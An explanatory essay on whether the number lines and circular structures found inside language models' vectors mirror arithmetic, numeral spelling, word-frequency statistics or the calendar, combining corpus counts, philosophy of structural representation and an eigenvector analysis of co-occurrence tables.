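# Whether learned number structure mirrors arithmetic itself or the statistics of arithmetic text

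## What could a model's number structure be mirroring?

A language model learns to continue text, and in training it forms an internal record for every word or symbol. Researchers have found a good deal of order in the records for numbers. Parts of the records are arranged along a line from small numbers to large. Other parts are arranged in circles, so that numbers with the same last digit are close together, and the months of the year form a ring. Arithmetic contains lines and circles of this kind, but so do the decimal digits, the calendar, and the habits with which people write numbers, and a model learns mostly from what people have written. Which of these the records represent, if any, is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one about what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another.

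### Numbers inside a language model

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed list. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, as Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Convergent Evolution*. The model therefore receives 137 as a single symbol, which doesn't show that people write the number with a 1, a 3 and a 7.

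A language model is trained to predict the next token. Given "six plus eight is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The procedure doesn't check whether the sum is correct, so if the writer had put 15, it would have pushed the model towards 15. In training, an output counts as right if it matches likely text, whereas someone who asks a finished model for 6 + 8 usually wants the correct answer. The two standards mostly agree because people mostly write down correct sums.

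The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The point for 911 starts at a fixed position, the token's embedding, and moves as each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, so 911 can end up at a different point in a story about an ambulance than on an invoice. A model's number geometry is the pattern of distances and directions among its vectors for numbers.

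Researchers can't interpret a 4,096-dimensional vector by looking at it, so they train a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from a weighted sum of the coordinates. Fu and colleagues trained probes to recover a number's remainder from its vector, such as the remainder of 7 when 137 is divided by 10. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the vector, but not that the model uses it.

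Some of the structure researchers find this way is periodic. A periodic feature, or Fourier feature, of period T is a part of the vector that repeats every T numbers. With T = 10, it has the same value for 7, 17 and 137. Two such features, sin(2πn/10) and cos(2πn/10), together place each number n on a circle, like a clock face with ten hours.

Learning what a model uses requires a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal vector during a run and observes how the output changes. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B which month comes six months after August, copied part of an internal vector from that run, and wrote it into a run on an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to output 14. August is the eighth month and 6 + 8 = 14, so the copied part evidently encoded a plain sum. A probe can also find a ring of months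 in the same model, but the model seems to have computed the sum without using it.

### Isomorphism, exact and approximate

"Mirroring" has an exact sense in mathematics, called isomorphism. Two sets are isomorphic with respect to chosen relations when their members can be paired one to one in a way that preserves those relations exactly. For example, the four possible remainders after division by 4 (0, 1, 2 and 3) can be paired with the positions of a dial at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Adding 3 and 2 gives 5, which leaves remainder 1. Turning the dial by 270 degrees and then by 180 gives 450, a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is paired with 1. Every other sum also matches, so the pairing is an isomorphism for the addition of remainders. It does not preserve "smaller than", because the dial passes from 3 straight to 0 and has no lowest or highest position.

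A near-isomorphism preserves most of the chosen relations, or preserves them approximately. For example, placing four numbers on a line in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 keeps five of the six pairs in the right order. Placing them at 1, 2.1, 2.9 and 4 keeps every pair in order, but the gaps are 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 when they should be equal. Learned vectors are noisy, so a near-isomorphism is about the most we can expect from a language model, and a single noisy arrangement can be nearly isomorphic to several different structures.

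### Four candidate targets

A target is a structure outside the model that its number geometry might represent. Four candidates deserve to be taken seriously.

One possibility is arithmetic itself, meaning the whole numbers with their order, the step from each number to its successor, addition, and remainders. Ten has no special status in arithmetic. Division by 7 leaves remainders just as division by 10 does, and 100 is the square of 10 just as 121 is the square of 11.

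The numeral system, the way people write numbers, gives ten its importance. The last digit of a base-ten numeral determines the remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10, but not by 7. Numerals also have their own kind of closeness, measured by edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another.

The structure could also mirror text statistics, meaning how often people write each number, and with which other words and numbers. Finally, it could mirror regularities in the world that text describes. Seasons return after twelve months, a clock returns to its starting point after 24 hours, and a solution at 791 parts per million is slightly stronger than one at 785. Text does not always describe the world accurately. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) mentions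 the centipede, whose name literally means "hundred legs" and whose French name means "thousand legs", although some species have as few as 28.

Arithmetic and spelling, two of the candidates, give different distances from 100. In arithmetic, 99 is one step from 100, while 200 is a hundred steps away. In spelling, 200 is closer because changing one digit turns 100 into 200, an example from Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* Getting from 100 to 99 takes three edits, one deletion and two replacements. By edit distance, 1000 and 101 are equally close to 100, each one edit away.

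Marjieh and colleagues turned the same conflict into a practical problem. Someone needs a compound at about 785 parts per million and has one tube at 685 and another at 791. The numeral 685 shares two digits with 785, while 791 shares only one, but the 791 tube is the better choice because its concentration is much closer.

### How people write numbers

Dehaene and Mehler (1992), in *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, compared seven languages and found that number words generally become rarer in all of them as the numbers get larger, except that frequency rises again at reference numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100. They considered four explanations: accidents of sampling, regularities of notation, biases in the environment, and limits on how the human mind represents number. They favoured the last, proposing that the mind has a compressed scale for quantity,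 with certain numbers as landmarks. They also warned other experimenters that size and frequency are easily confounded because small numbers are more common, a warning that also applies to anyone who finds a number line inside a language model.

Later counts are much larger. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, extracted more than 1.7 million numbers from the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words compiled in the early 1990s. The number 1 occurs 302,676 times, 2 occurs 180,079 times and 3 occurs 98,035 times. Zero, which is right next to 1 in arithmetic, comes only 57th in the ranking, with 4,216 occurrences. The jumps at round numbers are steep:

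| Number | Occurrences | One below | One above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,819 | 881 | 429 |
| 1,000 | 6,975 | 182 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,778 | 13 | 9 |

So text statistics also set 100 apart from 99. They do not simply follow spelling either, since 100 appears about 35 times as often in the corpus as 101, which differs from it by only one digit.

Roundness comes in degrees. Woodin and colleagues fitted a regression to the frequencies of all numbers from 1 to a million. Their coefficients imply that, with size and the other kinds of roundness held fixed, a number's expected frequency is about 86 times higher if it is a single digit times a power of ten, such as 300 or 7,000. For numbers built from quarters of a power of ten, such as 250 and 750, the factor is about 46. For merely being a multiple of five, it is about 1.06, and the data are compatible with no effect. Both 750 and 815 are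 multiples of five, but people write them at very different rates.

Part of the reason is that people use round numbers for both exact and approximate quantities. A lecturer with 99 listeners may well report a hundred, but nobody uses 103 to mean "roughly 100". Pajot and colleagues found some evidence of this in Google Books, where multiples of five are about one and a half times as frequent after "about" as after "exactly", adjusting for how common each word is.

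Years depart from arithmetic in a different way. Woodin and colleagues used a regression to account for size and roughly how round each number was, and the ten numbers that people used most in excess of its predictions all lay between 1984 and 1993, just before the compilers finished the corpus. In *Numbers in Context*, Woodin and Winter (2024) sorted 3,600 numbers from American English by hand and found that quantities dominated overall, but years dominated between 1,000 and 10,000. Recent years were also especially frequent on the web. For *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira queried a search engine in December 2004 and got 3.03 billion pages for the number 2004, out of about 8 billion pages, compared with 154 million for 1000. The counts fell steeply and smoothly going back from 2004. In the training text of a later model, the peak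 would be at a later year, even though the arithmetic properties of 2004 would be the same.

Some frequent numbers hardly involve quantity. In the British corpus, 999 and 80486 appear more often than their magnitude would suggest because the first is an emergency telephone number and the second was a microprocessor. Page references to one news archive also cause a bump in frequency between about 36,000 and 40,000. That bump is a real statistic of the text, but it reflects nothing about numbers and very little about the world. Such uses are a minority, however. In a conference abstract, also titled *Numbers in context*, 83.4% of the hand-sorted numbers are quantities, 11.8% are places in a sequence and 4.8% are labels.

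The numbers 12, 24 and 60 are harder to interpret because they stand out in text, in convention and in arithmetic. In base ten neither 12 nor 24 looks special. Yet Pajot and colleagues, who counted number words from 1 to 99 in six languages, found that 24 is more frequent than 26 in every one of them, and 36 more frequent than 34. English builds these four numerals from the same words (twenty, thirty, four, six), so the words themselves can hardly explain the difference. The explanation might be arithmetic, since 24 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 and 26 is 2 × 13, or it might be convention, since days have 24 hours and eggs come by the dozen. But people probably chose those conventions because numbers with many divisors are easy to share out. Pajot and colleagues think this is also the likely origin of the Babylonian base 60, from which we still have sixty minutes in the hour.

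The possible sources of a model's number structure also differ in their cycles. On a 24-hour clock, 23 is next to 0, although the two are 23 steps apart on the number line and their numerals share no digits. A ring with a period of 7, 12 or 24 would therefore fit weekdays, months or hours, and one with a period of 10 would fit the written digits.

### Why the candidates agree so often

The four candidates differ in many ways, but it is hard to tell which one a model's geometry follows because they depend on one another over most of their range.

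People designed the numeral system to track arithmetic. The school method of adding and carrying always produces the numeral for the sum, as when it turns 68 and 57 into 125. Numerals under this procedure are therefore isomorphic to the numbers they name with respect to addition, and the two candidates differ only on other relations, such as how many digits change from one numeral to another. Even on that relation they usually agree locally, because nine in ten steps from one number to the next change only the last digit, as from 136 to 137. The step from 99 to 100 changes every digit and adds a new one, which makes it a good test but an untypical step.

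Smaller numbers tend to appear more often in text because people encounter groups of three more often than groups of 27, can count them more easily, and choose units that keep numbers small, such as ten minutes instead of 600 seconds. In the data of Pajot and colleagues, size alone accounts for 82% of the variation in the logarithm of frequency for the English words for 1 to 99. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) also reports that frequency declines with size in web text of the kind used to train language models. If one direction in a model's vectors recorded only how common each number is, the numbers along it would still be in roughly reverse order of size.

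The contexts in which number words appear also reflect quantity. Rinaldi and Marelli (2020), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, trained a simple network to predict words from their neighbours and measured how similarly people use different number words. In a wide range of languages, the similarity depended on the ratio between the numbers. Weber's law describes the same dependence in perception. People can easily tell a crowd of 10 from a crowd of 20, but not a crowd of 110 from a crowd of 120, although both pairs differ by ten. If the use of number words in text already follows these ratios, a model's number geometry will resemble a sense of quantity even if it only copies the text.

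Arithmetic even leaves marks on plain frequency. To explain the extra uses of 24 and 36, Pajot and colleagues suppose that people construct every number from 1 by adding and multiplying, and that each operation has a cost. In the simpler version of their model, the predicted frequency of a number n comes from its cheapest construction:

f(n) = the largest value of f(i) × f(j) × c, over all pairs with i + j = n or i × j = n,

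where c is one constant for addition and another for multiplication. With only three adjustable values (the frequency of 1 and the two constants) this reproduces 83% of the variance in English, though it misses the peaks at multiples of ten. A fourth value, for the tendency to round to the nearest ten, brings it to 96%. In a variant that adds up all the ways of making a number, the largest contribution to 24 comes from 4 × 6, and the largest to 26 from 25 + 1. They take this as evidence about the human mind, and allow that practical convenience, as with the egg boxes, may explain some of it. On either reading, a model that had learned only how common each number is would have picked up some facts about divisibility along the way.

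Finally, text reflects the structure of the world it describes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that how often two months appear together in writing depends only on the interval between them, so the calendar's circular structure is present in the word counts before any model learns from them.

### Origin, resemblance and content

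Three questions about a model's number geometry are easy to confuse. The first is where it came from, which researchers can answer by changing the training text, the tokenizer or the model's design and then training again. The second is what it resembles, which they can answer with only the finished vectors and a description of each target. It may well resemble all four targets, some more closely than others. The third is what it represents, meaning what an internal state is about and therefore what would make it accurate or inaccurate.

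Suppose a model's vector for 100 lies closer to its vector for 200 than to its vector for 99. These same vectors are wrong if the distances between them represent differences in quantity, but right if the distances represent similarity of spelling.

The origin of the geometry also doesn't settle by itself what the geometry represents. A town map traced from an older map takes every line from that map and resembles it more than it resembles the town. It is still a map of the town, and if a street has since closed, the map is wrong about that street even if the tracing was accurate. Similarly, a number geometry that arose entirely from text statistics might represent quantities, or it might represent only the text.

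## Can resemblance alone settle which structure is represented?

Some philosophers hold that a map represents a town because its lines and dots are arranged in the same pattern as the streets and junctions. On this view, the geometry of a model's number vectors would likewise represent whatever shares its pattern. If resemblance were enough, we could compare the vectors with each of the four candidates and pick the match, without asking how the model learned the vectors or what it does with them.

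### Representation as shared structure

Vectors can resemble numbers in how they relate to one another. The vectors for 7 and 8, for example, may be closer together than those for 7 and 50, as the numbers themselves are. This is second-order resemblance, and it doesn't require the vectors to share the numbers' own properties, such as being odd or large. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, gives an example from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who asked people whether two pictures showed the same object at different rotations. The time they took grew in proportion to the angle between the pictures, so the delays were related to one another as the angles were, even though a delay is nothing like a rotation.

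Artiga (2026) lists ten versions of the idea, including Swoyer's from 1991. Swoyer was interested in how people learn about one thing by working on a stand-in, as an engineer does with a scale model in a wind tunnel. Shared structure would explain why conclusions about the stand-in also hold for the thing it stands for. In *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, O'Brien and Opie (2004) used shared structure in a theory of the mind, but they also required that the system interpret the resembling state.

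Cummins (1996) gives the purest version of this view in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, explains that for Cummins a representation simply is an isomorph, and it equally represents everything it is isomorphic to. Cummins regards this as how mathematicians ordinarily use the word "representation", and as harmless as long as content does not become indiscriminate.

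Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses structural similarity to address whether a model trained on text can have states that are about anything except text. Vectors learned separately from two languages form such similar shapes that a program can line them up and extract a bilingual dictionary without seeing a translation. Søgaard argues that this would not work if models learned only how pieces of text bear on one another. Language models' vectors also line up fairly well with those of image models and with recordings of brain activity. Søgaard calls the result "weak" reference, because the match is with other representations of the world and not with the world itself. Søgaard does not explain reference by resemblance alone either, and concludes that external causes, such as the training data and the people behind it, also contribute.

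This evidence is weaker for number words than for most other words. Dehaene and Mehler found much the same frequency pattern in all seven languages they studied, so a program could match "hundred" with "cent" partly because both are far more common than the words for neighbouring numbers. A successful match would show that the two sets of vectors share a structure, but that structure could reflect either quantity or usage.

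### A number line bent by word frequency

An invented example makes it easier to compare the theories. Suppose a model arranges its numbers along one direction, and that a number's position depends only on how rare it is in text. With the counts from the British National Corpus, 1 at the start, and one unit for every tenfold drop in frequency, seven of the numbers have these positions:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 99 | 101 |
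|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 2.54 | 2.85 |

The line matches the order of the numbers by size fairly well, with 16 of the 21 pairs among the seven numbers in the right order. The other five pairs are wrong because 100 comes before 99, and zero comes after 1, 2, 3 and 100. The line matches how often people write the numbers perfectly, because we built it that way. A theory of content should tell us whether the model represents size slightly wrongly, frequency correctly, both, or neither.

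### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued that our experience corresponds in structure to the external world, and that structure is therefore all we can know of it. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it. In the passage that Isaac quotes, Newman argues that we can arrange any group of objects to fit any structure, as long as the group is the right size.

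For example, suppose the vectors for 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie in that order along some direction. The relation "further along than" then holds for six ordered pairs: 2 is further along than 1, 3 is further along than 1 and 2, and 4 is further along than all the others. Now take any four things, such as a teaspoon, the Moon, Portugal and last Tuesday, and pair them with the vectors in that order. In logic a two-place relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so we can define one that matches, even though these things don't seem to stand in any such relation. Let the Moon "outrank" the teaspoon, Portugal outrank the teaspoon and the Moon, and Tuesday outrank all three. The pairing now preserves the relation exactly, so the vectors are isomorphic to the four things, and on the pure theory the vectors represent those things.

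This result was guaranteed. Four things form 16 ordered pairs (counting each thing with itself), and a relation can include or leave out each pair, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations. The relation we need is one of these, whatever the vectors are like. The method fails only if there aren't exactly four things. In this sense, Llama 3's thousand number tokens would be isomorphic to any thousand things, including numbers, numerals, word frequencies or grains of sand.

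The freedom to choose the pairing causes trouble even when the relation is an ordinary one. We can pair the seven positions along the bent line, from left to right, with the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 99, 100 and 101, and the order matches exactly. The vector for 1 then represents 0, the vector for 100 represents 3, and the vector for 0 represents 99. This is absurd, because the vector for the token 100 should represent the number 100. The reason it should is that people use that token to write that number, which is a fact about usage, not resemblance. Millikan makes the general point that an isomorphism is defined only once someone has specified the objects and relations on each side, and often some of the pairings too.

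So on the pure resemblance theory, the bent line represents the frequencies, the sizes and any seven teaspoons equally. It has no errors only because the theory doesn't single out any one thing that the line is supposed to represent.

### Restricting the relations

The obvious objection is that using "outranks" was cheating. According to Isaac, Russell, Carnap and later David Lewis all gave roughly this reply, arguing that only relations that are real or natural features of the world count, not lists that somebody made up.

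This rules out the teaspoons, but it helps much less with the four candidates, because "smaller than", "differs in one digit from" and "written more often than" are all relations that people had reasons to study before anyone looked inside a language model. The result also depends on what "natural" means. If it means physically real, the rule favours numerals and text, which exist as ink and pixels, and excludes arithmetic altogether, since numbers have no physical relations. If it means simple and fundamental, "smaller than" does far better than a count taken from British writing before 1994. Either way, we would have decided what the bent line represents without learning anything about the model.

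The number of dimensions creates a further problem on the model's side. Position along a direction is as real a relation as vectors have, but there are a great many directions. Suppose three numbers lie in a plane, with 1 at (0, 0), 2 at (1, 0) and 3 at (0, 1). Scoring each point by its first coordinate plus twice its second gives 0, 1 and 2, the usual order. Twice the first plus the second gives 0, 2 and 1, which puts 3 before 2. The second minus the first gives 0, −1 and 1, which puts 2 before 1. All six orders can be produced this way. By the same algebra, if none of a thousand vectors with 4,096 coordinates is an exact weighted sum of the others, some direction puts them in any order we like, with any spacing. Newman's difficulty therefore returns even without invented relations. Researchers can guard against it by finding a direction with some of the numbers and testing it on the rest,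 because an arbitrary order gives no basis for predicting where the remaining numbers fall. An order by size would pass that test, but an order by frequency could too, since frequency falls fairly smoothly with size.

Isaac doesn't think natural relations need any special metaphysical standing, and argues that the objection confuses proving that some isomorphism exists with answering the question that was asked. We can pair the whole numbers one to one with the fractions, but not in a way that preserves their order, because between any two fractions there is another. Someone could invent a new order for the fractions that does match, but nobody would accept this as an answer, because the relations have to be settled first. Isaac adds that we should accept an isomorphism only if there is a reason for it to hold, such as a mechanism that produces the match. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel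 recorded from cells in a cat's visual cortex, they had to find what the cells responded to among the features of the scene that reached the cells through the eye, rather than stipulate it. The cells turned out to respond to moving edges.

I think this is the best of the replies, but it isn't really a defence of resemblance alone.

 

For a language model, the mechanism is training on text. This would favour the text-based candidates for the bent line if a pattern always represented what it was derived from. But a pattern can be derived from one thing and still represent another, as the traced map does.

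Søgaard's answer to Newman has three parts. The first is that the relation among the vectors is fixed as cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. This fixes the relation on the model's side, but Newman's trick was to invent one on the other side. The second is that the match is at best a homomorphism, a structure-preserving mapping that may send several things to one, as when we send every whole number to its last digit. But this is a weaker demand than isomorphism, so more structures meet it, and the two sides no longer need to have the same number of things. The third part is the one that rules out invented relations. It requires the relations to be interpretable, which means they must correspond to recognisable concepts such as distance in time or being a kind of something. An invented ranking of teaspoons fails this test, while size and frequency both pass it.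 Søgaard's theory thus allows the bent line to be about something outside the model, as Søgaard intended, but doesn't determine which thing.

Requiring a close fit is useful only for choosing among a few structures that we have already selected on other grounds. By itself it makes matters worse, because an invented relation can fit perfectly, which a real one seldom does.

### When two structures match exactly

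Even with a short list of candidate structures, measuring fit cannot always decide between them. Numerals under the school method of adding are isomorphic to numbers under addition, so vectors that preserve addition match both equally well. Less noisy vectors would not help, because noise weakens both matches by the same amount. Similarly, a ring of twelve points matches the months, the hours on a clock face and the remainders after division by twelve equally well.

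A structure can also match itself in more than one way. For example, if we add the digits 0 to 9 and keep only the last digit of each sum, 4 + 8 gives 2. If we then triple every digit and again keep only the last digit, 4 becomes 2, 8 becomes 4 and 2 becomes 6. The sum still holds, because 2 + 4 = 6. Multiplying by 7 or 9 also works. Addition alone therefore can't settle whether the point we label 4 on a model's circle stands for 4 or 2. If neighbours on the circle must also remain neighbours, only two readings are left, clockwise and anticlockwise, and if multiplication must hold too, only the original reading is left.

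Adding relations is a good way to break ties between structures, and adding edit distance is enough to separate numerals from numbers. But the two structures are then no longer exactly isomorphic, so the question becomes which of them the vectors fit better.

### When the match is only close

We can rank the candidates if we keep each vector with its own token and compare order alone. The order along the bent line matches the order by size for 16 of the 21 pairs and the order by frequency for all 21. If the line represents whatever it fits best, it represents frequency.

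The best-fit rule can count a mistake as a correct representation. Suppose the model uses this line to decide which of two numbers is larger, and answers that 0 is larger than 3. That is an error about size, but under the rule the line contains no error, because it correctly records that people write 0 less often than 3. The less the line matches size, the stronger the case becomes that it never represented size, so the rule removes errors where we would most want to find them.

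The same thing happens in less extreme cases. Suppose the line is bent halfway, so that each position reflects a blend of the number's size and its rarity. Neither size nor rarity alone now fits perfectly, but "size, adjusted for how common the number is" does. If we allow blends like this as candidates, one of them will always fit perfectly, and the model can never be wrong. If we don't allow them, the model can make errors, but only those that remain after we have chosen the interpretation that makes it most accurate.

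Cummins describes a similar problem, known as the disjunction problem, for theories that say a state represents whatever causes it. If a horse sometimes causes the state that we took to mean "cow", the state apparently means "cow or horse", so it identifies the horse correctly.

The best-fitting candidate may still be the right one. The bent line may really be a record of frequency, which would be useful to a system that predicts text. But a close fit doesn't establish this, because a badly drawn map of one town could happen to match another town very well and still be a bad map of the first. The line's fit with frequency is no accident, but an argument based on that fact relies on how the line arose, not on resemblance alone.

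### Cummins on what a representation is for

Cummins's own solution is to separate a representation's content, which is what it matches, from its target, which is what a system is using it to represent. The best-fit rule treats the two as one. Cummins writes, "Error lives in the gap between target and content". For example, a chess program that is looking ahead needs to represent the position that a certain series of moves would produce. It instead represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects a good move. The representation fits the stalemate exactly, but it is still an error because its target was the other position.

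So far, "content" has meant what makes a state accurate or inaccurate, but for Cummins that also depends on the target. The bent line is inaccurate if its target is size and accurate if its target is frequency. In the next chapter, *More about Error*, Cummins treats accuracy as a matter of degree, so 16 pairs out of 21 can count as fairly good. He also distinguishes errors that a system could have avoided from errors that its way of representing forces on it. For instance, a single straight line can't put 9 next to both 8 and 0 while keeping all ten last digits evenly spaced in a ring. This is a forced error if the target is the ring, but it isn't an error if the target is the order of the digits.

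Resemblance can't determine what a representation's target is. Cummins holds that function does. For example, a chess program may have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, and whatever the program stores there has the current position as its target, even if it matches some other position. But the programmers of a language model did not set aside a variable for size. A target also belongs to a particular use of a representation, not to the representation itself. The same bent line could be accurate when the model uses it to guess the next word and inaccurate when the model uses it to compare two prices. If so, it would be a mistake to look for one structure that the geometry represents.

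Cummins warns against equating accuracy with effectiveness, so we can't find the target just by asking which reading makes the line most useful. A field mouse that mistakes many crows for hawks may do better than one that identifies birds more accurately but more slowly. Similarly, a distorted scale of size might help a model more than a faithful one if the faithful one required too much computation.

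Millikan, whose own theory is close to Cummins's, doubts that knowing the target is enough. The chess program's data structure could depict any chess position, given a suitable rule for reading it. Similarly, if the bent line's target is size, we could read the line by the earlier rule that was absurd as a claim about the tokens, or by a table that converts each position on the line back into the number whose frequency it records. With the table, position 1.31 means one hundred and position 2.54 means ninety-nine, so the line has no errors about size. To call it inaccurate, we have to suppose that something in the model treats "further along" as "larger".

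For Millikan, the relevant rule is the one that the user of the representation has evolved or learned to apply. This makes what is represented depend mostly on the user, and Shea, in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, asks whether the isomorphism in Millikan's theory still explains anything. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, keeps a role for it by requiring an exploited correspondence, one that the system relies on and that explains its success. The seven positions on the bent line are the same whether the later layers treat a number further along as larger or as rarer, so applying this requirement means finding out which they do.

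## Can patterns of co-occurrence produce circles and number lines by themselves?

A language model might represent the months as a ring because it has learned how the calendar works, or only because the names of neighbouring months often appear near each other in text. Researchers can test whether co-occurrence is enough by studying models that learn from nothing else. Word embedding models such as word2vec (2013) give each word a single fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear close together. Karkada and colleagues found that these models also arrange the months in a ring and the years along a curve, and explained why mathematically.

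### Counting neighbours

The co-occurrence counts come from the English Wikipedia of November 2023, keeping only its 25,000 most common words, which left 2.72 billion words of running text. Two words co-occur when they are within sixteen words of each other. Closer pairs get more weight, from 16 for adjacent words down to 1 for words sixteen places apart. P(i, j) is the weighted share of all pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) is word i's overall share.

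Common words often co-occur just because they are common. If writers scattered words at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i) × P(j), so the interesting quantity is how far the real figure departs from that. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures this:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

The value is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, about 0.69 for twice as often, and about −0.69 for half as often. It is minus infinity for words that never appear together, which is awkward to work with, so Karkada and colleagues use a close substitute. They divide the difference between the actual and chance frequencies by the average of the two. The result is about 0.67 for twice as often and −0.67 for half as often, and it always stays between −2 and 2.

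Dividing by P(i) × P(j) removes most of the effect of how common each word is, so the co-occurrence score is a different statistic from the plain frequency behind the bent line. Two numbers with very different frequencies can still have a high co-occurrence score.

### From counts to coordinates

Word2vec adjusts its vectors until the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) is high for words that appear together and low for random pairs. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that with enough dimensions, the inner products would equal the PMI scores. Real models have far fewer dimensions than words, so they have to approximate the scores, and for a decade it was unclear which approximation they learn. Karkada, Simon and colleagues answered this for a slightly simplified word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and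 Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025).

Their answer involves eigenvectors. Take the table M of co-occurrence scores and give every word a number. Then, for each word, add up all the numbers, weighting each one by the score in that word's row. If every word's result is the same multiple of the number it started with, the list of numbers is an eigenvector of the table and the multiple is its eigenvalue. Any symmetric table is a sum of such patterns:

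M(i, j) = λ₁v₁(i)v₁(j) + λ₂v₂(i)v₂(j) + …

Here v₁(i) is the first pattern's value for word i, and λ₁ is that pattern's eigenvalue. If the vectors can have only d dimensions, keeping the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues minimizes the total squared error. Word i then has the coordinates √λ₁v₁(i), √λ₂v₂(i) and so on, because the inner product of two such vectors gives the sum above. In the simplified model, training picks up these patterns one after another, starting with the strongest.

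The simplification replaces word2vec's training objective with a polynomial that is close to it when the vectors are small, and chooses weights that make every pair of words count equally. The analysis doesn't establish which approximation a model learns under most other weightings. But on two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified models closely matched word2vec in the patterns they learned and their scores on standard tests. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) uses the same table to explain why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Those words differ in yes-or-no attributes such as sex, whereas months differ in their position on a cycle.

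### Four seasons

A small invented case shows how a circle comes out of a table of scores. Suppose each season scores 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0 with the season opposite:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

If spring has the value 1, summer 0, autumn −1 and winter 0, the weighted sum in the spring row is 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = 1. The summer row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the autumn and winter rows give −1 and 0. These sums equal the original values, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. So is the pattern 0, 1, 0, −1. If every season has the value 1, each row adds up to 1.8, which is the eigenvalue for that pattern. The alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 is multiplied by 1 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. The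 four eigenvalues are therefore 1.8, 1, 1 and 0.2.

The pattern with eigenvalue 1.8 gives all the seasons the same coordinate. Researchers usually remove it by centring the vectors, which means subtracting their average from each. This leaves the other patterns unchanged, because each already adds up to zero. The two patterns with eigenvalue 1 now have the largest eigenvalue. With each pattern rescaled to length 1, they put spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71), which is a circle in calendar order. The alternating pattern adds a small third coordinate, 0.22 for spring and autumn and −0.22 for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle. The real months also form a saddle, which researchers call a Pringle, after the crisp.

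This circle comes from a symmetry of the table, which stays the same if we shift all the seasons by one step. Addition modulo 4 (adding remainders after division by 4, which matched the four-position dial) has the same symmetry, so the circle matches it perfectly even though the "text" contained no arithmetic.

The symmetry doesn't determine which pattern is strongest, however. If neighbours score a and opposites score b, the circle's eigenvalue is 1 − b and the alternating pattern's is 1 − 2a + b, so the circle is stronger only if a is larger than b. Suppose the calendar stayed the same but writers mostly contrasted summer with winter and spring with autumn, so that a is 0 and b is 0.4. The circle would then have eigenvalue 0.6 and the alternating pattern 1.4, and the strongest coordinate would group summer with winter.

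### Months and years

The same reasoning works for any number of items. Put n items around a ring and let C(d) be the score of two items that are d steps apart. Give item m the value cos(2πkm/n), a wave that rises and falls k times on its way around. In the weighted sum for item m, most distances d occur twice, once ahead of it and once behind, with the same score each time. Because

cos(x + y) + cos(x − y) = 2 cos x cos y,

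the two together contribute the item's own value multiplied by 2C(d) cos(2πkd/n), and this multiplier is the same for every item. (An item directly opposite occurs only once and contributes half as much.) So the wave comes back multiplied by a constant:

λₖ = C(0) + C(1) cos(2πk/n) + C(2) cos(4πk/n) + … + C(n−1) cos(2πk(n−1)/n)

A sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue as the cosine, and together they place the items on a circle. If the scores fall off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, so the items go around the circle exactly once in the strongest two dimensions.

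In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence score of two months falls roughly exponentially as the interval between them grows. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the measurement on a much smaller sample of 17 million words. The interval alone accounted for 87% of the variation in the scores, and the median angle between successive months on the main circle was 31 degrees, compared with the 30 degrees the theory predicts. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle inside Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. In word embeddings, May fits the circle poorly because "may" is also a verb and a single fixed vector has to represent both meanings. In Gemma, this distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.

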